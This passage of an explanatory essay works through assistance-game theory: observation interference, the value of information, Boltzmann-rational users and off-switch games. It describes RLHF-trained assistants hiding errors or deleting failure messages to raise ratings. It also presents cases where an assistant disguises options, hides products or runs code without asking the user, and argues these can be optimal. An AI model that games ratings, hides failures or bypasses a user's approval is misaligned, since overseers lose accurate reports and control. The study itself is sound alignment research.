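Each player chooses actions using only their own past observations and actions, plus $\theta$ in the human's case. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher average return:

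$$J(\pi_H, \pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, h_t, a_t; \theta)\Big].$$

In Lang and colleagues' model, the log depends only on the machine's state. Here, observations can also depend on the players' actions, so an assistant can change what the human sees without changing anything else.

RLHF is a case of this framework. The assistant produces trajectories, and the human sees part of two of them and can only pick one. The table compares this with a case where the human has something else to decide.

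| Part of the game | RLHF | Installing CUDA for an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Human's action | Pick one of two trajectories | Run the experiment or don't |
| Assistant's action | Produce trajectories, then act on what it has learned | Install CUDA with or without a log |
| What the human sees | Some or all of each trajectory | A message, or nothing |
| What the human's action changes | What the assistant knows | The return |

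RLHF is only one way for the assistant to play the game in the middle column. An optimal assistant would take into account what the human could not see.

### An assistant that turns the log on

The right-hand column is Example 4.1 in the paper by Emmons and colleagues. An assistant has to install CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off by default. It can turn logging on before the installation, which succeeds half the time. The user sees a success or failure message if logging is on, and nothing otherwise. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Not running it is worth 0.

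Without the log, running the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on average, so the user declines and gets 0. With the log, the user runs it after a success message and declines after a failure message, for an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. In the optimal pair of policies, the assistant therefore turns logging on, even though half the messages will report failure.

In the earlier CUDA example, an assistant trained by RLHF hid its errors because error messages lowered its score. Here an error message stops the user from running an experiment that would lose them 2 points. The assistant would share that loss, so it does better by reporting the failure.

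The result depends on both players' policies, though. If the user has given up on experiments and no longer looks at the log, turning logging on gains nothing. While logging is off, the user is right not to run experiments. Neither player can improve the result by changing alone, so this pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, but they would gain 0.5 if they changed together. Every optimal pair is a Nash equilibrium, but this case shows that a Nash equilibrium need not be optimal.

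### Why a decision-maker gains and a rater doesn't

Let $b$ be the user's probability that CUDA works. Suppose for a moment that the experiment goes ahead whatever the log shows, and the user only rates the job. Their score is the return they expect:

$$b \cdot 1 + (1 - b) \cdot (-2) = 3b - 2.$$

With logging off, $b = 0.5$ and the score is −0.5. With logging on, the score is 1 after a success and −2 after a failure, which also averages −0.5. The log makes individual ratings more accurate but leaves the average unchanged.

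This holds for any log, as long as the user's beliefs are calibrated. Calibrated beliefs must average out to the true success rate, however much or little each message reveals. The score is a straight-line function of $b$, so its average depends only on the average of $b$. In general, the average of the expected return given the log is the average return:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[G \mid o]\big] = \mathbb{E}[G].$$

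This explains why, as Lang and colleagues point out, $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ for an ideal reasoner who knows the assistant's exact policy.

A user who can decline the experiment gets the better of two options:

$$V(b) = \max(0,\ 3b - 2).$$

$V$ is 0 until $b$ reaches two thirds, and then it rises. A function that bends upwards like this is *convex*, which means that its average over several beliefs is never lower than its value at the average belief. Here $V(0) = 0$ and $V(1) = 1$ average to 0.5, while $V(0.5) = 0$.

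The argument extends to any number of actions. The expected payoff of each action is linear in the user's beliefs, and the maximum of several linear functions is always convex. More simply, the user could always ignore the message and act as they would have without it, so choosing the best action after reading it cannot be worse on average. Decision theorists express this by saying that the value of information is never negative for a single agent.

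The same formula shows how much a log is worth. If CUDA installs with probability $p$, a log that always reports the result raises the user's average payoff by

$$p - \max(0,\ 3p - 2).$$

This is 0.5 when $p$ is 50%, 0.4 at 80% and 0.1 at 95%. The log is worth most when $p$ is two thirds, because without it the user would be indifferent between running the experiment and skipping it. When $p$ is near 0 or 1, the log is worth little, because the user would nearly always make the same choice without it.

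An assistant that maximises a calibrated rater's average score therefore gains nothing from logging, and would leave it off if it lost even 0.01 points by turning it on. An assistant that shares the decision-maker's return would give up as much as 0.5 points to have logging on.

A log can improve even a passive evaluator's feedback, because the learner needs to know which runs went well. Emmons gave the example of a robot that turns off the lights before it starts working. Someone watching might have perfectly calibrated expectations about what the robot does in the dark, but they can't give useful feedback on what it did this time.

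### Taking the log at face value

These results depend on calibrated beliefs, which a user may not have if the assistant chooses what to show them. Emmons and colleagues say that a human "observes naively" if they act as though nobody had interfered with their observations. If a thermometer shows 37 degrees, such a person assumes the temperature is 37 degrees and doesn't wonder whether the assistant chose that number.

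Suppose CUDA installs successfully 80% of the time, and the assistant sees the result first and can delete the message. Logging also sometimes breaks by itself, but rarely enough to ignore when computing averages. A user who observes naively assumes a missing message is due to one of these breakdowns and learns nothing about CUDA from it, so they still believe there is an 80% chance that CUDA installed.

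| What the assistant shows | Rater's average score | Decision-maker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Every result | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Successes only | 0.88 | 0.4 |

In the column for the rater, the experiment always goes ahead and its true average return is 0.4. Showing every result gives an average score of 0.4 too. Showing only successes more than doubles the average score, because the user gives 1 to each success and 0.4 to each hidden failure, whose true return is −2. An assistant trained on these ratings would learn to delete the failures.

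An assistant that shared the decision-maker's return would show every result. If it deleted the failures, the naive user would run the experiment after every missing message and do no better than with no log. A user who knew the assistant's policy would know that a missing message meant a failure, and their average payoff would be 0.8 again.

Misread information can be worse than none. In the earlier case where CUDA installs half the time, a user who expects the log to print only errors will take silence to mean success. If the assistant suppresses all errors, this user runs the experiment every time and averages −0.5. Without any log, they would have declined and got 0.

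### When one log is better than another

So far the log has shown either the true result or nothing, but many real logs are unreliable. Suppose logging is on, CUDA installs half the time, and the message is right in a fraction $q$ of cases. After a success message the user believes that CUDA works with probability $q$, so running the experiment is worth $3q - 2$. At $q = 0.8$ that is 0.4, and since a success message appears half the time, the log is worth 0.2. The log has to be right more than two thirds of the time to be useful, because otherwise the user has no reason to run the experiment even after a success message. At $q = 0.6$, for example, the user would decline and the log is worth nothing.

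To compare how informative observations are, Emmons and colleagues use a definition that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell in the early 1950s. One observation is at least as informative as another if we can produce the second from the first without knowing the true state. For example, we can turn a perfect log into one that is right 80% of the time by flipping each message with 20% probability. We can't turn the 80% log back into a perfect one, because we don't know which messages to flip.

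A user with a perfect log could do the flipping themselves and then behave like a user with the worse log. They would get the same average payoff, so acting sensibly on the perfect log must be at least as good. This argument doesn't depend on the experiment's payoffs, so it works for any decision. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one signal is at least as good as another for every decision problem, it is at least as informative in this sense.

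Many pairs of signals have no such ranking. If one log shows only whether CUDA works and another shows only how much disk space is left, which one is better depends on what the user has to decide. The number of bits a signal carries doesn't determine how useful it is either. Filan said in the AXRP interview that a person could receive many bits about the exact shade of a robot's arm without deciding anything better, while a single bit about whether the robot has gone on a murderous rampage could matter enormously.

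In the paper, *observation interference* means taking an action that gives the human a less informative signal than another action with the same effects and the same immediate reward. Leaving logging off in Example 4.1 is an example. Theorem 4.2 covers any POAG in which the assistant has no private information, meaning the human could work out from their own observations everything the assistant has observed. Every such game has an optimal pair of policies with no interference, and the human can observe naively.

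The proof uses the same trick as the flipped log:

1. Take any optimal pair of policies in which the assistant sometimes interferes.
2. Replace each interfering action with the more informative one. This changes neither the state nor the reward.
3. Have the human degrade the better signal themselves, so that they act on the same information as before. They know when to do so because they know everything that the assistant has observed.
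4. The human takes the same actions with the same probabilities as before, so the average return is the same and the new pair is also optimal.

This step only shows that a human with the better signal can do at least as well as one whose signal the assistant has degraded. It doesn't assume that real users would degrade their own information. There may still be other optimal pairs in which the assistant interferes, for instance by hiding a detail that doesn't affect any decision.

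The shared reward function matters because when people have competing interests, more information can make all of them worse off. If everyone learned in advance whose houses would burn down, for example, nobody could buy fire insurance. Emmons and colleagues cite earlier work showing that games where everyone has the same payoff avoid this problem, but that work covered games in which everyone acts once, at the same time. In a POAG, the players act over many steps, and each player's actions also affect what the other sees.

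### Is it bad to be kept informed?

Overjustification, the failure in which an assistant gives up some true return to correct the user's low opinion of it, seems less clearly a failure when the user has decisions to make. Filan told Emmons he liked the idea of a robot making an effort to keep him informed, especially if he was worried about its behaviour or designing the next version. The robot does worse at its task by definition, but he wondered how much that should worry anyone.

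Emmons replied that he wouldn't necessarily call overjustification a new danger. He sees it as a trade-off between being well informed and having the task done well, both of which people want. He even described it as a hopeful sign about RLHF, because RLHF rewards an assistant for revealing successes the user would otherwise miss, as well as for hiding failures.

Suppose the user has to read the log in Example 4.1 whenever logging is on, and reading it takes time worth $c$ points. The average payoff is then $0.5 - c$ with the log and 0 without it. The assistant should turn logging on if $c$ is below 0.5 and leave it off if $c$ is above 0.5.

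By contrast, suppose a suspicious passive evaluator gives CUDA only a 20% chance of working when they see nothing. The experiment goes ahead regardless, so its true average return is −0.5 without the log, but this evaluator scores it at 3 × 0.2 − 2 = −1.4. With logging on, the score is $-0.5 - c$, so RLHF would turn logging on whenever $c$ is below 0.9. The log doesn't affect what happens, so its true benefit is zero and the evaluator loses $c$.

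| Cost of reading the log | What RLHF learns from the suspicious rater | Best for the passive rater | Best for the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Turn logging on | Leave it off | Turn logging on |
| 0.7 | Turn logging on | Leave it off | Leave it off |
| 1.0 | Leave it off | Leave it off | Leave it off |

When showing the log carries a penalty of 0.3, it is overjustification for the rater but serves the decision-maker well. At that penalty, showing it lowers the true return only if the return leaves out what the user does next. Filan's intuition is therefore right for a user who will act on the information, provided that the penalty is small enough. At 0.7, the log wastes both users' time, but RLHF would still turn it on because of the rater's suspicion.

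His remark about the next version of the robot suggests that looking at one job at a time can undervalue the log. Suppose the developers also find a fault by reading the log once, and fixing it raises CUDA's success rate to 80%. Every later job is then worth 0.4 even with logging off, compared with 0 before. Over ten later jobs, that adds 4 points to the log's value, which a return covering only the first job would leave out. With those points included, the log would be worth reading if the penalty for reading it were below 4.5.

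Filan also suggested that overjustification is a downside of worrying about deception, because the robot has to prove that it isn't doing something terrible out of sight. Emmons agreed that it can be seen that way. But in Example 4.1 the log is worth 0.5 even though the user has no doubts about the assistant's honesty. Nobody knows in advance whether CUDA will install, so even a perfectly trusted assistant would have good reason to report its failures.

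Developers also have some control over how much time and effort it takes to provide information. As Emmons pointed out, they can build tools that help people check what an assistant did on their computer or on the internet. Those tools take developers' time to build and evaluators' time to use, but they could lead to better feedback. He thought it should be possible to measure this trade-off. The calculation above does so for a single log, but only because we know the payoffs, the success rate and what the user will decide. If the user could choose whether to open the log, offering it would do no harm however long it took to read, because a user who didn't think it worth the time could leave it closed.

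### Why these games are hard to solve

The software example needs only a few lines of arithmetic, but larger POAGs can be extremely difficult to solve. A POAG is a two-player *decentralised* POMDP, the standard model for several agents who share a reward but see different things. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that planning for two or more such agents over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Most researchers believe the same is true of NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved it. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that solving a decentralised POMDP may take double exponential time in practice.

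Counting policies shows how quickly the problem grows. Suppose each player has two actions and sees one of two observations after each step. A policy must specify an action for every sequence of observations the player might have seen. Over three steps there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 such situations, so each player has $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies. Over five steps each player has more than two billion, and over ten steps about $10^{308}$.

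A single agent with partial information has just as many policies, but it can summarise everything it has seen in one belief about the state of the world. Two agents with separate observations can't do this so easily, because the right action for one also depends on what the other has seen and will do. Finding an optimal policy for a single agent is PSPACE-complete, which is still hard but probably easier than the two-agent problem. Treating the human as part of the environment therefore makes the problem much easier if the human's policy is fixed. It doesn't help us find the best pair of policies, because then we have to find the human's policy too.

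Communication can make the problem easier. If the human and the assistant shared all their private information, they could plan as a single agent, which Emmons and colleagues see as a reason to let the two communicate. But messages take time to read, and people can misunderstand them. Emmons and colleagues also argue that their results remain useful in games that nobody can solve exactly, because a hard game can contain an easy decision about whether to show someone a message.

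### Learning to work together

One response to this hardness is to aim for a good pair of policies instead of the best pair. Earlier algorithms for assistance games performed well in experiments but had no guarantee of efficient learning. In 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gave the first algorithms with such a guarantee, for a simplified game that repeats over many rounds.

In each round, the human learns their preference for that round and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds with an action of its own. Both then see the same reward, between 0 and 1. Preferences can change from round to round, but their sequence is fixed in advance, so it doesn't depend on how the players behave. The human's action earns reward directly and also gives the assistant a clue about what the human wants.

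The authors measure success by assistance regret, with an added factor $\alpha$. Over $n$ rounds, it is

$$\alpha \cdot (\text{reward of the best fixed pair}) - (\text{reward earned}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the players are trying to match the best pair. The algorithms' guarantee is for $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret for this $\alpha$ grows no faster than $n^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero and the players eventually earn at least about 63% of the best possible reward. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

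The number of joint policies is enormous. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are $10^{20}$. But once the assistant has settled on a response to each human action, the human effectively has a menu of actions, each paired with a response, and picks the item that best suits their current preference. The value of the menu is again a maximum over the human's options. Adding an item helps less when the menu already has many good ones, and efficient algorithms can use these diminishing returns to find a menu that is close enough to the best.

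The players also have to coordinate without a central planner. In the paper's solution, the human works out a plan for both of them and plays their own part, and the assistant learns by trial and error how to respond to each action. This works if the human rarely changes the plan and the assistant adapts quickly when they do. If the two agree on a code beforehand, the human can announce a new plan through a sequence of actions, and the regret over $n$ rounds grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. Halving the average regret then takes about 4 times as many rounds, compared with about 16 times as many without the code.

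The theorem shows that useful guarantees are possible in restricted games even though the general problem is hard, but it makes the demanding assumption that the human follows the prescribed algorithm. It also assumes that the assistant sees the true reward after every round. If that reward came from a user's rating of a log, the assistant would again be learning from how good the outcome looked. Information in this game flows from the human to the assistant, whereas in Example 4.1 the human needs to learn what happened on the machine. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case where the assistant has private information too.

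## Why an assistant may withhold information from a decision-maker

The assistant that turned logging on had no private information, so the user could work out everything it knew from the same messages. By Theorem 4.2, the two then never need observation interference to do as well as possible. Emmons and colleagues find three situations in which an assistant that fully shares the user's goals may still do best by showing the user less: when it knows something the user doesn't, when it needs to find out what the user wants, and when the user is prone to mistakes.

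### Hiding the versions that won't work

A user types a command that lists the available versions of CUDA. There are ten versions, but only some are available, and only some of those work with the other software on the machine. Installing a version that is available and compatible earns 1 point, and anything else earns 0. Only the assistant can see which versions are compatible. It can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list before the user sees it.

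The assistant can remove any combination of the ten versions, so it has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible actions. All of them except removing nothing count as interference, because a user could cross out the same versions from the full list but couldn't restore them to a shortened one. But interference can help the user. Suppose six versions are available and two of them are compatible. A user with the full list has to guess and picks a working version one time in three. If the assistant removes every incompatible version, the user sees only the two that work and earns the point whichever they choose.

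Emmons and colleagues prove that every optimal pair of policies for this game involves interference. The user can observe naively, taking the list at face value and installing anything on it, without decoding a signal or even knowing that the assistant has changed the list.

The assistant shortens the list only because it has no other way to pass on what it knows. Theorem 4.5 assumes a free channel to the user that can carry all the assistant's observations, and shows that some optimal policy pair then has no interfering actions. In the proof, the assistant sends the user everything it has observed, which leaves it with no private information, and the remaining steps follow the proof of Theorem 4.2. With such a channel, the assistant in the example would leave the list alone and tell the user which versions are compatible.

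### One action or a whole policy

The shortened list helps the user a lot, but it is less informative than the full list if we look at the assistant's action by itself. The assistant might have removed those versions at random. But a user who knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions can tell from the shortened list that the remaining ones are compatible, which the full list doesn't show.

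Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition. A policy interferes with observations *at the policy level* if, at some step, the assistant could have followed another policy that had the same effects on the state and the reward but gave the human a strictly more informative signal. This definition considers how informative the signal is to someone who knows the assistant's policy. The filtering policy doesn't interfere in this sense, because nobody could derive its list from the full one without knowing which versions are compatible.

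Theorem 4.7 shows that every POAG has an optimal pair of policies without interference at the policy level, even if the assistant has private information. The proof again replaces an interfering policy with a more informative one and lets the human discard the extra information. Because there may be infinitely many policies, these replacements might never end. The proof avoids this by choosing, among the optimal policies for each step, the one that leaves the human least uncertain about the state on average, as measured by entropy. Such a policy exists because average entropy varies continuously over a closed and bounded set. Any more informative policy would leave the human even less uncertain, which contradicts the choice.

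The result can still involve many interfering actions. Suppose a thermometer shows a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold and between 0 and 40 when it is warm, and the assistant has better information about the temperature. The assistant can replace each reading with its own best estimate. Each replacement, considered alone, counts as interference because it overwrites a signal about the weather with a fixed number. But a user who knows the assistant's policy learns more about the temperature than they would from the original readings.

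The policy-level definition also covers physical actions. If the assistant knows that a door is locked and tries the handle in view of the user, the user learns that it is locked. Not trying the handle can count as interference, because the user learns less even though the door's state is the same. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that both definitions are imperfect. For example, an assistant that stops showing the user which version of Linux they have may count as interfering, even if the user saw it a minute ago and it can't have changed.

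They avoid the word "deception" because, if the human knows the assistant's policy, interference makes the human less certain but leaves their beliefs calibrated. The same is true if the human doesn't know the policy but has calibrated probabilities for the policies it might be.

"Interference" is a reasonable term for the theory, though it is not very informative about users who don't know what the assistant is doing. A naive user whose assistant deletes failure messages ends up with false beliefs. Whether interference deceives a user depends on what the assistant hides and what the user knows about the assistant's policy.

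### Disguising a choice to learn a preference

The assistant may also need information from the user. Suppose a user picks one of two computers, or nodes, in a cluster to run a job. Each node is optimised for either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs are made by either Intel or AMD. The user cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about Intel versus AMD, but the assistant knows neither preference. Later, the assistant will have to choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for the user.

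Suppose both of today's nodes are CPU nodes, one Intel and one AMD. The user's favourite is worth 1 point and the other 0. In the later job, the right type of node is worth 10 points and the wrong type 0. If the user picks their favourite today, the assistant learns which brand they like, but nothing about which type of node is right for the later job.

The assistant can, however, make one of the CPU nodes look like a GPU node. The user then picks according to the preference that matters later. If each preference is equally likely to go either way, the average results are:

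| What the user sees | Today's job | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CPU nodes | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| One CPU node and one false GPU node | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

The disguise costs half a point today, because the user can no longer choose their preferred brand, and gains 5 points later.

Another way to earn 10.5 points is for the user to see the true list and pick the first node if they prefer GPUs and the second if they prefer CPUs, whatever the brands. Theorem 4.7 guarantees that a solution of this sort exists, but this one requires the user and the assistant to have agreed on a code, and the user to ignore which node they prefer. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. They say that a human "acts naively" if they pick the option with the best immediate reward whenever their choice doesn't affect the future state of the world. Such a person won't accept a worse node to send the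 assistant a message.

Proposition 5.2 shows that in some games, including this one, every optimal pair has either a human who doesn't act naively or an assistant that interferes at both the action and the policy level. This remains true even if the assistant has no private information or can send the human any message, because the human holds the information that the assistant lacks. If both can communicate freely, however, Theorem 5.3 shows that there is an optimal pair in which the human acts naively and the assistant doesn't interfere. In this game, the user states their preference and then picks the node they like.

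The assistant could instead ask the user which type they prefer. Emmons and colleagues agree that asking makes sense when the assistant has one decision to make, but say that it becomes cumbersome when there are many. In this example, though, a single answer would settle the preference for all later jobs. The disguise also looks much more like deception than the shortened list did, because the user may now choose a GPU node that doesn't exist, whereas choosing from the shortened list gave them what they expected. A user who knew about the trick could allow for it and would still have reason to pick the type they prefer, since some of the GPU labels they see are genuine. But few users would be happy to discover that their assistant had been testing them this way, and the payoffs don't account for that.

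### Sparing an error-prone user a hard choice

So far the user has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that they are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, so they make more mistakes when the options are close in value. They need to run a command with one of two flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show them the full manual page, which gives the flags' exact values, or a short summary, which gives only their ranking.

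A user who reads the summary knows that the better flag is worth 4 on average. They choose it with probability $\sigma(4)$, or about 98%, so their average return is

$$4 \times \sigma(4) \approx 3.93.$$

A user who reads the manual sees a gap of 1 half the time and a gap of 7 the other half, and earns

$$0.5 \times \sigma(1) + 3.5 \times \sigma(7) \approx 3.86.$$

The summary is better, although it contains strictly less information. When the manual reveals that the gap is only 1, the user picks the wrong flag 27% of the time, and their greater accuracy when the gap is 7 doesn't make up for this. The earlier argument for information relied on a user who always takes the best option, whose payoff is a convex function of their beliefs. A Boltzmann-rational user facing a gap of $x$ earns $x\,\sigma(\beta x)$ on average. At $\beta = 1$, this function is convex below a gap of about 2.4 and concave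 above it, so the average payoff over different gaps can be lower than the payoff at the average gap.

In this example, the least reliable users do better with the manual than with the summary. At $\beta = 0.1$ they earn about 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary, and the manual stays ahead until $\beta$ reaches about 0.77. A very unreliable user gains a lot from learning that the gap is 7, because a gap of 4 isn't enough to make them choose well. Emmons and colleagues prove that for a single decision, extra information never hurts when $\beta$ is small enough. When $\beta$ is large enough, users do worse after learning only how much better the best option is, though the loss shrinks towards zero as they approach perfect rationality.

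They also show that for every positive $\beta$ there is a game in which the best assistant for a Boltzmann-rational human has to interfere, at both levels, even though neither player has private information. A message from the assistant wouldn't remove the incentive to interfere, since the human isn't missing any facts. The incentive disappears only if the human plays optimally, in which case Theorem 4.2 applies.

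It is unclear how much this example tells us about real users. The paper motivates it by saying that people are more likely to misread a long, complicated page, but the calculation doesn't include length. The manual does worse because its readers learn that the difference between the flags is sometimes small, and the Boltzmann formula makes them more likely to choose the worse flag when it is. A user who always chose flag 1 when told it was better, however small the difference, would earn 4 on average with either page. But a person who gets lost in manuals might gain more from the summary than the 0.07 points in the example.

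### An experiment with five products

Emmons and colleagues combine private information and human error in a simulation where a user chooses one of five products. Each product $i$ has two scores, $H_i$ and $R_i$, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth $H_i + R_i$ to both the user and the assistant. The user sees only the $H$ scores. The assistant sees some of the $R$ scores and can hide products. The user picks from the remaining products by the Boltzmann rule, using $H_i$ alone, and draws no conclusions from which products are missing.

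The experiment compares assistants that always hide a fixed number of products, from none to four. For any given number, the best products to hide are those with the lowest $R$ scores, counting any score the assistant can't see as 0.5. When a product is hidden, the user can in effect infer that its $R$ score is low, but can't take advantage of its $H$ score if that is high. The experiment averages the results for each setting over 30,000 simulated games.

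The first test fixed the assistant's private information at two $R$ scores and varied $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which meant making the choice itself, even though it knew less about the products than the user did. As the user became more reliable, hiding products did more harm because it removed options that the user could judge well. The best number to hide then balanced the benefit of using the assistant's information against the harm of giving the user fewer options.

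The second test varied how many $R$ scores the assistant saw. When it saw none, each additional hidden product lowered the average payoff, which is consistent with Theorem 4.2. The more scores it saw, the more it gained by hiding products, but hiding too many was still harmful.

The problem is simple enough to work out exactly if the assistant sees all five $R$ scores and the user always picks the visible product with the highest $H$ score.

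| Products hidden | Average $H$ of the user's choice | Average $R$ of the user's choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.33 |

Hiding two or three products is best. Hiding four does no better than hiding none, because it replaces a choice based only on the user's information with one based only on the assistant's. If the assistant could tell the user all the $R$ scores and the user added them up correctly, the average would be about 1.48. Hiding two or three products therefore provides a little over half the benefit of full communication.

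The simulation shows how the trade-off works in one game with an assumed model of the user. It involved no human participants, and Emmons and colleagues say that other models of humans and tests with people are still needed.

### Asking before acting

An assistant can also leave a user out of a decision by not asking them. This matters most when the decision is whether to switch the assistant off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering a plan worth $U$ to a human. The robot can carry out the plan without letting the human intervene, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

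A rational human allows the plan when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$. This is never less than the value of the better of the other two options, $\max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$. Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability 70% and −10 with probability 30%. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, while waiting is worth 7 because the human blocks the plan whenever it is bad. As before, the gain is the value of information, but here the robot gets that information from the human.

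The argument depends on treating the human as a decision-maker. If the robot assumed that the human pressed the switch at random, regardless of $U$, waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off. The argument also depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that knows the plan is worth 1 gains nothing from a rational human's decision, and it does better by going ahead if the human approves such plans only 73% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

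In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, and also knows $U$. But the people most worried about off switches have in mind very capable AIs that might know much more than their users. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each player have private information. As before, the players share a payoff, the human is rational, and there is no penalty for asking.

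In one of their examples, a user wants to delete some files. Their operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only they know which. The assistant has some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

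| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running anything. On version 1.0, the code is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so the user agrees. The user earns −1 or 5 in the two cases where they agree and 0 in the other two, which averages to 1.

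The assistant and user do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code earns 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. When asked about modern code, the user refuses on version 1.0, which earns 0, and agrees on version 2.0, which earns 5. The average is 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. The assistant bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time. This benefits the user, because a user on version 1.0 who can't see the code would refuse even when it would have worked.

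Private information doesn't always have this effect. If the assistant knows nothing useful beyond what the user knows, there is an optimal pair in which it always asks, even if neither of them sees the full state. If the user knows nothing useful beyond what the assistant knows, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never asks. This might suggest that giving users more information could make assistants ask more often.

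That can backfire. In a second version of the example, the operating system is equally likely to be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version, the best assistant always asks, and the user agrees only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the user sees the full version number, the best assistant runs type A without asking and asks only about type B, and the user then refuses only on version 1.0. The average payoff rises to 4/3 because the user and assistant can avoid the −5 and still run the code in every other case. The user is better off, even though the assistant consults them half as often. Giving an assistant less information can also make it ask less often.

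Garber and colleagues argue that people may still have reason to object to an assistant that maximises the user's payoff without asking, because the payoff in a model may leave out part of what people want. In the file example, the table doesn't include the value to the user of being consulted. If the loss of control from each unauthorised deletion reduced the user's payoff by more than 1.5 points, the assistant should always ask. A designer who left out that loss would get an assistant that bypasses the user but still looks optimal by the designer's measure.

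The examples are small and chosen to make a point, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such situations arise in practice. The examples also cover only one round, so an assistant can't ask which operating system the user has and remember the answer for later rounds.

### Can't the assistant just tell the user?

In most of these examples, a sentence or two would solve the problem. The assistant could name the compatible versions of CUDA, ask which type of node the user likes, or say that the code is legacy code. In the file example, a user who knew both the version and the code type would make the right choice every time, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always ask first. A natural objection is that the case for withholding information rests on an artificial restriction, since chatbots can already send text of any length.

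Emmons and colleagues accept that an unrestricted communication channel could usually be made available, but give two reasons why an assistant might still withhold information. Reading messages takes time and effort, while their theorems assume that communication requires neither. The user also has to understand each message reliably and act on it, and Emmons and colleagues expect that people and AIs will sometimes fail to understand each other.

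The file example shows how much the first reason can matter. Suppose every question deducts $c$ points for the user's lost time, whether or not it comes with an explanation of the code. An assistant that always explains and asks earns $2 - c$. One that runs legacy code without asking, and asks only about modern code, earns $1.75 - c/2$. Always explaining and asking is therefore better only if $c$ is below 0.5.

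An assistant may also withhold information because it has more than the user would read. Emmons and colleagues point out that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model from Google, could already process about two million tokens at once, or roughly 100,000 lines of code. If an assistant passed on everything after reading that much, nobody would read it, so the assistant has to choose what to leave out.

A limited channel can affect whether the assistant asks at all in unexpected ways. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the players more possible messages never lowers their best average payoff, since they can ignore the extra ones. They also show that there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant always asks, provided it can communicate everything it has observed. If the user can communicate everything they have observed instead, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never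 asks, because it can make the decision itself.

Between these extremes, allowing the assistant more messages or the user fewer can make the assistant ask strictly less often in every optimal pair. One reason is that asking itself conveys information. In the file example, a user who knows the assistant's policy can infer from being asked that the code is modern. When the assistant can also send a few messages, the most useful combination of messages and questions may involve fewer questions.

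Signalling is only part of the explanation. Garber and colleagues also consider a user who draws no conclusions from being asked and decides only from their own observations. In the file example, this user makes the same choices as before, so the assistant still does best by running legacy code without asking. Giving such users better information can even lower the average payoff, because they may then make decisions that fit badly with what the assistant knows. An assistant that could choose what such a user sees would then have a reason to show them less.

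Better communication therefore removes some reasons for withholding information but doesn't guarantee openness. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere with observations and let users override the interference. In the CUDA example, the assistant could add a line under the list saying that it has hidden four incompatible versions, with an option to show them. The line takes a second to read and helps the user tell this assistant from one that hides things for worse reasons, which they couldn't do from the shortened list alone.

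## Evaluators who respond to the AI or choose feedback for its effect

A user who relies on an assistant for months will find out some of what its logs leave out. If a computation crashes after a log that showed no errors, and this happens again a week later, the user will start to interpret such logs differently. The condition *fixed belief map* then fails, because the trained assistant changes the user's beliefs, which in turn influence what training rewards.

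### Why neither trust nor suspicion lasts

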